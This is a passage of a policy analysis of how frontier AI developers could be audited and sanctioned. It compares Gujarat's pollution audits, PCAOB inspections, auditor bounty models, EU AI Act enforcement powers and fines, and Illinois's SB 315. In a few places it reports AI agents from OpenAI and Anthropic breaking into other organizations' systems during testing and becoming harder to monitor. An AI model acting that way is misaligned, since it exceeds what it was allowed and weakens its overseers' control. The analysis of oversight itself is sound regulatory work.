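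The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors get a higher fee but no back-checks, a factory can still bribe them. If they face back-checks but still need clients to hire them, a reputation for leniency still wins them business. An auditor assigned at random won't take proper samples if the fee doesn't cover the cost. A legislature that adopts only one of the four changes shouldn't expect the same results.

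### Doubling the inspections

During the same period, the team tested whether more frequent inspections would help. The regulator's own inspectors visited factories separately from the private auditors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The extra visits had to be assigned at random rather than by the regulator's judgment.

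The factories that received extra inspections improved their compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the main problem was poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about who was polluting. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

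The penalties probably also contributed, since a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to fear another visit if the regulator rarely punished small violations.

The two experiments suggest that a regulator with weak auditors should improve its auditors before paying for more visits. They don't show that audit quality always matters more than frequency, because they changed different things and nobody tested the effect of doubling the number of honest, well-targeted inspections.

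An agency could visit every frontier AI developer because there are so few of them. The harder targeting decision is what to examine inside each company. An audit team with three weeks might concentrate on the most capable unreleased model or on internal tools with unusually broad permissions. But a developer that could predict those choices would hide its violations elsewhere, so the team should pick some subjects at random.

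### Inspecting the accountants

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by a 2002 law, inspects the firms that audit public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. The board chooses which audits to examine partly by risk and partly at random, and the audit firm has no say in the choice.

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview its staff. If the work didn't adequately support the auditor's conclusion, the board says so in a public report. It publishes wider problems with the firm's quality control only if the firm doesn't fix them within a year. The board can also fine auditors or limit their right to audit public companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains.

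*PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that PCAOB inspections improved audit quality and drove some weaker auditors out of the market. The paper itself examines whether auditors work harder because they fear the current inspection or because a bad result would bring closer scrutiny later.

In their model, the probability that the board reports a deficiency is

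r = q × π

where π is the chance that the audit is deficient and q is the chance that the board detects and reports a deficiency. An auditor can lower π by working harder. The board sets a higher q for an auditor whose last inspection went badly.

Liu and Matsuno illustrate this with invented numbers. Careful work costs the auditor 0.5, and a reported deficiency costs it 2. Careless audits are deficient 60 percent of the time and careful ones 20 percent. With a q of 0.23, careful work saves the auditor 0.23 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.18 in expected losses, which is less than the 0.5 it costs. After a bad inspection, q rises to 0.9 and the saving rises to 0.72, which is more than the cost. An auditor with a clean record also has some reason to work carefully, to avoid the higher q later.

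They compare this policy with one that uses a q of 0.27 for everybody. Over two rounds, the policy based on past results uses about 3 percent less monitoring and produces about 4 percent fewer reported deficiencies. This small gain comes from a simulation. Liu and Matsuno's paper proposes a study, and they have not yet estimated the model from real inspections. The model also holds fees and clients' behavior fixed, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a client replaces a strict auditor with a lenient one.

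An oversight body could easily apply the general idea to AI auditors by repeating a tenth of each auditor's work in normal years, then half of it after finding a serious error. It would spend less on checking reliable auditors, and every auditor would have a reason to protect its record.

### Why bounties can drive out good auditors

To improve AI audits, a government could pay auditors a bounty for each violation they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show how this could backfire.

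Auditors in the model choose whether to invest in good methods. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and earns 1 unit less than a bad auditor, which catches none. AI companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to develop their systems safely, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart.

Over many rounds, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Many companies learn to be safe only when they face a good auditor. The good auditor then has no violations to catch, so it earns no bounty but still pays for its better methods. Auditors stop investing in those methods, companies go back to being unsafe, and the bad auditors don't notice. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the good auditors never collect it.

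Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back if the auditor misses a violation it should have caught. The table shows what an auditor earns when the bounty or advance payment is 1.2 units and the company adapts to its auditor.

| Auditor | What the company does | Auditor's profit with a bounty | Auditor's profit with an advance payment |
|---|---|---|---|
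| Good | Develops safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Bad | Develops unsafely, undetected | 0 | 0 |

The second scheme makes good auditing profitable as long as the payment exceeds 1 unit, the extra cost of auditing well. Bova and colleagues also warn that bounties might tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, particularly when companies are behaving well. The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided both problems because it rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, whether or not they found a violation.

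The advance payment also has a weakness. If a company stays unsafe whatever its auditor does, even a good auditor will miss some violations and lose the payment. With a payment of 1.2 units, good auditors then lose money and stop investing. Bova and colleagues see this as useful, since it lets auditing fade away where the risks are low and strict audits would only slow innovation. But auditing could also fade away if a developer stood to gain so much from a dangerous shortcut that a 60 percent chance of detection didn't deter it. Under the model's formula, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units to keep good auditors working in that case.

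The argument against bounties also depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is before they act. If the government assigned auditors at random after the period under review ended, a developer couldn't adjust its behavior to the auditor it got. Bounties might then work better, although auditors would still earn less from them as better auditing made violations rarer.

### Applying this to AI developers

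Changing who pays would be fairly simple in AI. If six developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, an annual levy of $18 million would cover them, and a public body could use it to pay the auditors. Illinois will instead let developers hire their own auditors but ban financial conflicts of interest. Gujarat's old rules also tried to protect auditors' independence while letting factories hire and pay them.

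Regulators could also use the price of an audit to judge whether the work was done. In Gujarat, audit reports that sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements were a sign that nobody was taking them. If a frontier developer bought a supposedly thorough audit for a fraction of what the tests cost, regulators would have reason to examine it more closely.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Only three or four firms might be able to do a deep audit of an AI developer, and some of those may have worked for the developer before. If two firms remained, the developer would have an even chance of getting the more lenient one, but it still couldn't choose its auditor or fire it afterward. A new team might need months to understand a developer's systems, so it would make sense to assign each auditor for a fixed term of several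 years.

The benefits of paying auditors in Bova and colleagues' model also depend on the number of AI companies. Reducing that number from 50 to 10 weakens the benefits, while the same reduction in the number of auditors makes no difference. Frontier AI may have fewer than 10 companies.

Much more money is also at stake in AI audits. The least accurate auditors in Gujarat earned 17,500 rupees, or about $350, less per audit than the most accurate. An AI auditor might hope that a false report would win it a future contract worth $5 million. If there were a 20 percent chance of a back-check, and a back-check always exposed a false report, the auditor would have to lose more than $25 million when caught to be deterred. A small audit firm may not have $25 million, so much of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of losing its license.

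The biggest difference is that an AI audit has no equivalent of a pollution reading from a chimney. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree because one wrote better prompts. If auditors lost pay for every disagreement with the back-check, they would learn to copy the back-checker's methods, and both might miss the same danger.

Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated fairly exactly. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on a stored copy of the model, add up the computing hours again, or confirm when an executive approved a release. The stored copy is essential because the developer may have changed the model before the second team arrives. The PCAOB's approach seems more suitable for matters of judgment, such as whether the developer's safety culture is adequate. Its inspectors ask whether the auditor did enough work to support the conclusion, which allows for honest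 disagreement.

Back-checks also need a rule to check against, and they are more useful the more specific an AI developer's commitments are. Gujarat limited airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic meter, so an auditor who wanted to pass a dirty factory had to write down a false number. An AI auditor applying a vague safety framework could interpret it generously instead, and a second auditor would have trouble proving that the first had done anything wrong.

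Finally, if the same three or four firms audited the developers and back-checked one another's work, each might go easy on the others, hoping for the same treatment. Gujarat used colleges that couldn't compete for the audits for its back-checks. The closest equivalents in AI are probably the government institutes that already test frontier models, since they have the expertise and don't sell audits.

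## The EU AI Act: fines set as a share of turnover

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can inspect AI models itself or send experts it chooses. A developer therefore can't pick a lenient inspector, as the factories in Gujarat did. The maximum fine rises with the company's worldwide revenue, which EU law calls turnover. But the Act doesn't require annual audits, so inspections happen only when the Commission decides to conduct them.

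### What developers must do

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can add other models because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools, its guidance says. The rules cover any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

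Article 55 requires these developers to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says these risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

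These duties are broad, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Developers can sign it or show compliance another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

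The safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, these evaluators should be able to see the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards, since a thief could run the model without any.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. A developer with the most capable model in the world should have trouble using the first exception, since nothing comparable exists. The second is more worrying, because qualified evaluators are so scarce that a developer could often claim truthfully that none were available.

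None of this is a statutory yearly audit. An outside evaluator under the Code tests a model for particular dangers and doesn't have to judge whether the whole company obeys the law. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the need for an evaluation depends on the model, not on a fixed schedule. The Decoder reported that an early draft went somewhat further, naming the AI Office as a possible tester of models before release.

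It is unclear whether the Act requires developers to have outsiders test their models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outside testers. If Meta tested its own models thoroughly without hiring any, the Commission would have to argue that internal testing alone falls short of the Act.

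### From a letter to a market ban

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had a series of escalating powers over these developers. It usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

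If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedures, allows it to demand the model's weights, source code and access to the computers that run it. Evaluators can get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, so that the developer can't tune the model to their questions.

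On paper, this access is close to level 3 of the AI Assurance Levels, but it covers a particular model for a particular purpose and doesn't last for years.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement. The people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, so a strict reading of the rule could leave few candidates.

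Under Article 93, the Commission can then order a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any resulting promises legally binding. If an initial review suggests a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

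A ban could cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose the example developer earns a fifth of its $40 billion annual revenue in Europe. It would lose about $667 million for each month that all its models were off the European market, so a two-month ban would cost more than the largest fine available. A ban on one model would cost less. Bans would also hurt European businesses that rely on the banned models, and those businesses would surely complain to the Commission.

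The summer's amendments to the Act also gave the Commission control over AI products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own models. These powers include inspections and recurring penalties (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). They are separate from Article 101, which concerns the models themselves.

### How the Commission sets a fine

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of the following:

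- broke the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignored a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to carry out a measure ordered under Article 93
- refused access to a model for an evaluation

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the developer made in a structured dialogue or a code of practice. Every fine must be appropriate, as well as "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

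Gravity roughly corresponds to the expected harm, h, so the Commission has a legal basis for imposing larger fines for more dangerous violations. The list leaves out the developer's gain, g, and the chance of getting caught, p, which a regulator would need to apply the formulas g/p and h/p. The word "dissuasive" probably gives the Commission room to consider them, but it could equally set a fine that seems large enough without considering whether the developer profited from the violation.

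Article 101 also contains no explicit discount for a developer that reports its own violation. The Commission could reduce the fine for self-reporting, but the developer can't know in advance by how much.

Because there is a single cap, a developer can face the same maximum fine for refusing an inspection as for the violation the inspection would uncover. If it expects a fine near the cap for the violation, it may have little to lose by keeping the inspectors out. In that case, regulators have to rely on the threat of a ban to deter refusal.

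Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court proceedings does not count.

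### What the cap means for the example developer

For the example developer, 3 percent of turnover is $1.2 billion. A violation worth $200 million is therefore unprofitable only if the probability of a sanction, p, exceeds 200/1,200, or about 17 percent.

In the first worked example, one audit a year gave a p of 15 percent. The expected penalty is then $180 million, which is $20 million less than the developer saves by skipping its safeguard. With two audits a year, p rises to 25.5 percent and the expected penalty to $306 million, which exceeds the $200 million saved.

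That calculation assumes the Commission imposes the maximum fine. The table shows the results for smaller fines, with the same detection rates and the same assumption that half of all findings lead to a sanction.

| Fine as a share of turnover | Fine | p needed to deter | Audits a year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.2 billion | 16.7% | 2 |
| 2% | $800 million | 25% | 2 |
| 1.5% | $600 million | 33.3% | 4 |
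| 1% | $400 million | 50% | No number is enough |

A regulator that reserves the maximum fine for worse violations could lose the deterrent effect entirely. Even a developer that expected a $400 million fine would still have no reason to run the safeguard.

A delayed fine deters less. To a developer that discounts future money at 10 percent a year, $1.2 billion paid in five years is worth about $745 million today, which raises the required p to 27 percent and the number of audits to three. Revenue growth could offset this. If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, the cap will rise with the company's turnover during the case, and growth of 10 percent a year would cancel the discount exactly.

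It is harder to make the expected fine cover the harm than cancel the developer's gain. The skipped safeguard had an expected harm of $500 million, so at the maximum fine the probability of punishment, p, would have to reach about 42 percent, which takes six audits a year. The concealed capability had an expected harm of $2 billion, which the maximum fine would not cover even if punishment were certain.

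The Act has higher caps for other offenses. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a top rate of 7 percent of turnover for banned uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation. At that rate, the example developer could be fined $2.8 billion, and one audit a year would deter it from skipping the safeguard. It seems odd that the law allows a larger fine for a manipulative app than for mishandling a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

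### Should fines depend on turnover?

The best argument for a turnover-based cap is that it grows with the company. Frontier developers have grown so quickly that a fixed sum large enough to worry them today may be trivial in three years, and legislatures rarely update such figures on time. If the gain from a violation grows in proportion to revenue, the required p also stays the same. For a company with a tenth of the example developer's revenue and gain, it would still be 17 percent.

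But the gain from skipping the safeguard may not rise with revenue. A newer developer with $2 billion in turnover might also gain $200 million, because releasing first would win it customers and investors. Its maximum fine would be $60 million, so it would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. A conglomerate with $400 billion in turnover, most of it from other businesses, would face a maximum fine of $12 billion, so a p of less than 2 percent would be enough to deter it.

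Harm follows revenue even less closely. A model is equally dangerous whether a start-up or a conglomerate trained it, so the h/p rule would give both the same fine. Under the EU approach, 3 percent is a ceiling, so the Commission can consider gravity and fine a conglomerate less. But it can't raise a start-up's fine above the ceiling, which is too low.

A better design might set the maximum fine at the highest of three figures: a share of turnover, a multiple of the developer's gain from the violation, and a large fixed sum. A start-up might not be able to pay either of the last two, and the Commission would then have to rely on a ban. A dispute over the size of the gain could also last years, whereas turnover is easy to look up.

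Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning parent companies, so it is unclear whose turnover counts. EU competition law generally counts the turnover of the whole corporate group. If the courts read Article 101 more narrowly, a conglomerate could lower its maximum fine by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the recipients. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

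Mondaq describes two groups of letters. The larger group went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor discussed the matter with the AI Office. The other concerned safety, including security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. Its recipients included some of the companies with the most advanced models.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

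On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A few days later, Virkkunen told journalists that the AI Office was still analyzing the answers to its first requests and that formal investigations were a possible next step.

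As of late November, the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101 and no formal proceedings that could lead to one. Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court, so this is weak evidence about whether fines will come. The letters did restart the five-year limit for the conduct they concern, as any request for information does.

### How likely is a sanction?

Nobody can estimate p from a record with no sanctions in it, but we can look at its two parts, detection and punishment.

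The AI Office has few people to monitor AI companies. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was due to gain 38 staff for this work. Stein and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds. If half of the new staff worked on the five largest developers, each developer would get about four people, who would also have to read its incident reports and answer its lawyers.

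A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts helps the AI Office by advising it, and the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate models without a public call for candidates. The Office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. Most panel members, though, presumably have other jobs, and spending three months inside a company takes far more time than advising on a method.

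The AI Office also gets information from others. Developers must report their own serious incidents, employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. These channels can reveal problems that an evaluation would miss. In July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before the public knew. By November, however, Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing, as ECO reported.

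Detecting every violation won't deter developers if the Commission rarely punishes the ones it finds. At the maximum fine, the example developer is deterred only if it expects a sanction for at least one violation in six. European data protection authorities have imposed fines in very few of their investigations, but the Commission has been more willing to fine large technology companies. Just before its AI powers took effect, it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

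So p probably varies enormously by type of violation. Anyone can see that a developer hasn't published a required document, so whether the developer is fined depends almost entirely on the Commission's willingness to act. A skipped safeguard on an internal model is harder to detect. If the AI Office had a 10 percent chance of discovering it and punished half of what it found, p would be 5 percent and the expected penalty at most $60 million. For such violations, p seems likely to stay well below 17 percent until the AI Office evaluates models regularly. The Act sets no schedule for evaluations, so the office has to weigh each one against other uses of its staff's time.

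The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in coverage of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases think the Commission therefore has no power over the escapes. If they are right, p for such conduct is zero, whatever the AI Office's budget.

The Commission can reasonably counter that, under the Act's preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Virkkunen's requests covered secure testing environments, which suggests that the Commission believes it has authority over them. But preambles don't override articles, and a court may have to settle the question.

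### Too weak or too burdensome

Many critics think the Commission is too timid. In July, before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. But a Commission official said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The open letter to EU leaders in November called for use of the full sequence of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

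There is a good case for starting with letters that request information. A regulator that lost its first big case in court would weaken its threats against other developers, and a developer can be fined for answering a request falsely. But developers are now forming their first estimate of p, and a few more rounds of questions with no evaluation would lead them to conclude that it is low.

For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027, according to PPC Land. Frontier developers replace their models so often that this delay covers almost none of the most dangerous ones.

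In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for significant changes to the draft procedures, citing concerns about companies' rights of defense, the security of their models and legal certainty.

Security is the most serious of these concerns. A model's weights could be worth billions of dollars, and each additional person with access gives a thief another way to steal them. Turning off the developer's logs could make it harder to notice an intruder posing as an evaluator. The final regulation requires outside experts to keep information confidential and to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission could reduce the risk further by keeping its own logs when it switches off the company's.

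The procedures seem to give developers fairly generous rights of defense. The developer sees the findings before any decision, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally examine the unredacted file, and a court can replace the Commission's fine with its own. These protections also slow every case, which lowers the present value of the fine. A developer facing an emergency ban gets less protection, since the Commission can act on a first impression, and a mistaken ban could cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone corrected it.

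The American government objects to the fines themselves. After the Google decision, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. The AI Act applies equally to European developers such as Mistral, but most frontier developers are American, so most of the large fines would fall on them. If the Commission expected the US to answer each fine with tariffs, it might accept promises from developers instead of fining them, and developers would take that into account too.

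Finally, a developer could release its best models only outside Europe. The example developer would give up $8 billion a year to avoid a fine of at most $1.2 billion, which makes little sense. A company with few European customers might well do it, or at least release its models there later. Europeans would then go without the product but still face some of its dangers, since a model that helps with cyberattacks can harm people in countries where nobody can buy it.

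## Illinois: a yearly audit with small fixed fines

Illinois requires the yearly audit that the EU's AI Act lacks, but its fines are small. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. A developer that breaks it risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

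The audit requirement applies to "large" frontier developers, which Illinois defines as California does. A company that first meets that definition after 2027 has 90 days to hire an auditor. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the Act's main penalty section covers only the large ones. On Mondaq's reading, the law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever its offices are.

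### What the auditor checks

The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. Much like California's law, that section covers safety frameworks, reports on new models, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time. This gap seems odd after the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor can address incidents only indirectly, through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

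The framework must cover ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased model weights, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The example developer could therefore legally drop its $200 million safeguard by removing it from the framework and justifying the change. It would break the law only if it dropped the safeguard while the framework still promised it.

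The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes or copies. These rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The Act doesn't mention access to the models themselves, to computers or to staff. A developer could argue that "materials" includes its test results but not the model it tested. Depending on how courts interpret that requirement, the audit could resemble level 1 or level 2 of the AI Assurance Levels.

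The Act bans financial conflicts of interest and doesn't allow the auditor's pay to depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The Act provides no back-checks, no license for auditors and no penalty for an auditor who files a false report. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the state's cost of administering the law. It could have collected the audit fees the same way and assigned the auditors itself.

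### What the public and the state see

If the developer has not "substantially complied", or has deviated materially from the rules, the auditor's report must explain how and recommend fixes. The report's assessment of internal controls must cover whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The auditor lists its methods, the kinds of information it reviewed and its conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. The list of methods lets an outsider distinguish a thorough audit from a shallow one.

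The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

The attorney general and the state's emergency agency also get the redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer redact the report even when they ask to see it. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. An attorney general who suspected that a redaction hid a violation would probably need a subpoena to see the full report. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, since they exempted those reports from public records requests.

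The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would close several of these gaps. The auditor would publish the summary and judge whether the developer's redactions were proper. State officials could inspect the full report, and from 2029 only state-accredited auditors could conduct the audits. The bill keeps New York's maximum fines, which are the same as those in Illinois.

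### The fine against a $200 million gain

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The office can do so when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the law forbids, skips the audit, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation.

Illinois could fine the example developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, or about 40 minutes' revenue. The developer gains $200 million by skipping the safeguard, so it would come out $197 million ahead even if the larger fine were certain. With one audit a year and a sanction probability (p) of 15 percent, its expected penalty for a later violation is $450,000. Since p can't exceed 1, no number of audits would make a single fine of this size deter the violation. The EU could fine the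 same company up to $1.2 billion because its cap depends on turnover.

The fine may be less than the cost of a thorough audit. If that audit costs $3 million, as in the first worked example, a developer that hired no auditor would pay at most $1 million the first time. A level-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, less than the maximum fine, so the penalty gives developers a financial reason to buy a cheap audit but not a thorough one.

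A low cap may also discourage the attorney general from suing. The fines go into a fund for the attorney general's projects, which gives the office some financial interest in bringing cases. But if a lawsuit against a frontier developer cost $2 million, the fine for a first violation would cover at most half of that. An attorney general with many other cases might reasonably decide not to sue, which would lower p.

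### One violation or hundreds

The total could be much larger if a court counted each breach separately, because the Act sets its maximum fine "per violation" without defining a violation. The table shows how the total depends on the way violations are counted if the example developer skips its safeguard for a year. It assumes that a court punishes all the violations together and imposes the maximum for each.

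| What counts as a violation | Number | Total fine | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year | 1 | $1 million | Impossible |
| The skipped safeguard, one false report on a new model and four false quarterly summaries | 6 | $16 million | Impossible |
| Each week | 52 | $154 million | Impossible |
| Each day | 365 | $1.09 billion | 18% |

Courts seem unlikely to fine a developer for each day it skips a safeguard. Legislators wrote a daily fine elsewhere in the Act, $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a required disclosure about its ownership and contacts, but didn't write one for skipped safeguards. If courts did count by the day, two audits a year would be enough to deter the developer.

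"Subsequent violation" is also unclear. It could mean any violation after the first, as the table assumes, or only one that follows an earlier judgment. On the second reading, a court might cap each of the 365 days at $1 million, or $365 million in total. Deterrence would then require a p of 55 percent. No number of audits can achieve that in the worked example, because half of all findings go unpunished.

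Counting violations by duty seems easier to defend than counting them by day, since the Act lists the duties separately. A developer that skips a safeguard will often have to make false statements to hide it, and each false statement could be a separate violation. But the fines for the six violations would still total only $16 million, or 8 percent of the gain.

### What publication could cost the developer

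Publishing a bad audit report can hurt a developer even if the attorney general does nothing. In the worked example, one audit has a 30 percent chance of detecting the violation. For publication alone to deter the developer, it would have to expect a loss of $200 million / 0.3, or about $667 million, which is 1.7 percent of its yearly revenue. If each dollar of lost revenue also saved the developer 50 cents in costs, it would have to lose about 3.3 percent of its revenue.

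A loss of that size is plausible if banks, hospitals and government agencies refuse to buy from a developer that failed its audit. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act* mentions lost goodwill among AI users as a risk of breaking California's law. But nobody knows how customers will respond to an Illinois audit, because the first reports are more than a year away. Customers may not care about a risk that falls mostly on strangers, and if every large developer gets a critical report, they will have no better developer to switch to.

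Apart from the fine, publication is the pressure on the developer that the Act supports most directly, but the developer has a lot of control over what is published because it writes the summary and makes the redactions. An auditor can also describe a serious lapse in mild language and still conclude that the company "substantially complied".

Illinois relies heavily on published findings but lets developers choose their own auditors, and publication makes that conflict of interest worse. A $3 million fine gives a developer little reason to look for a lenient auditor, but a potential $667 million loss from publication gives it a very strong one.

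### Courts, customers and insurers

The Act doesn't authorize the attorney general to seek injunctions, so an attorney general who proves that a safeguard is missing can't use the Act's penalty section to have it restored. But Section 30 preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could try to get a court order under a general consumer protection or nuisance law, much as California's attorney general is doing in the case against OpenAI.

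Section 30 could also help victims. The Act creates no private right to sue over a violation, but someone hurt by a model could sue for negligence and offer the published audit as evidence. In the second worked example, the developer expected to pay $180 million in damages if victims had a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose an audit report recording the missing safeguard raised that chance to 90 percent. Since one audit detects the violation 30 percent of the time, the average chance would rise to 69 percent and expected damages would rise to $207 million, slightly more than the gain. The effect would be smaller if the developer restored the safeguard after reading the report.

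The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill by Senator Bill Cunningham, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 does not include this protection.

The Act gives customers and insurers only information. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance or bar public agencies from buying from a company that fails its audit. An insurer could still demand the full audit report before selling a policy and charge careless developers more, which would address Shavell's worry about insurers that can't see how careful a company is.

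### How California and New York lost their audits

SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Early versions of both required audits, but the final versions do not.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
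| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who pays to administer the law | Taxpayers | Large developers | Large developers |

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but by early September legislators had deleted that requirement. They also cut the maximum fine by 90 percent and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members of the Assembly, lists these changes without giving reasons.

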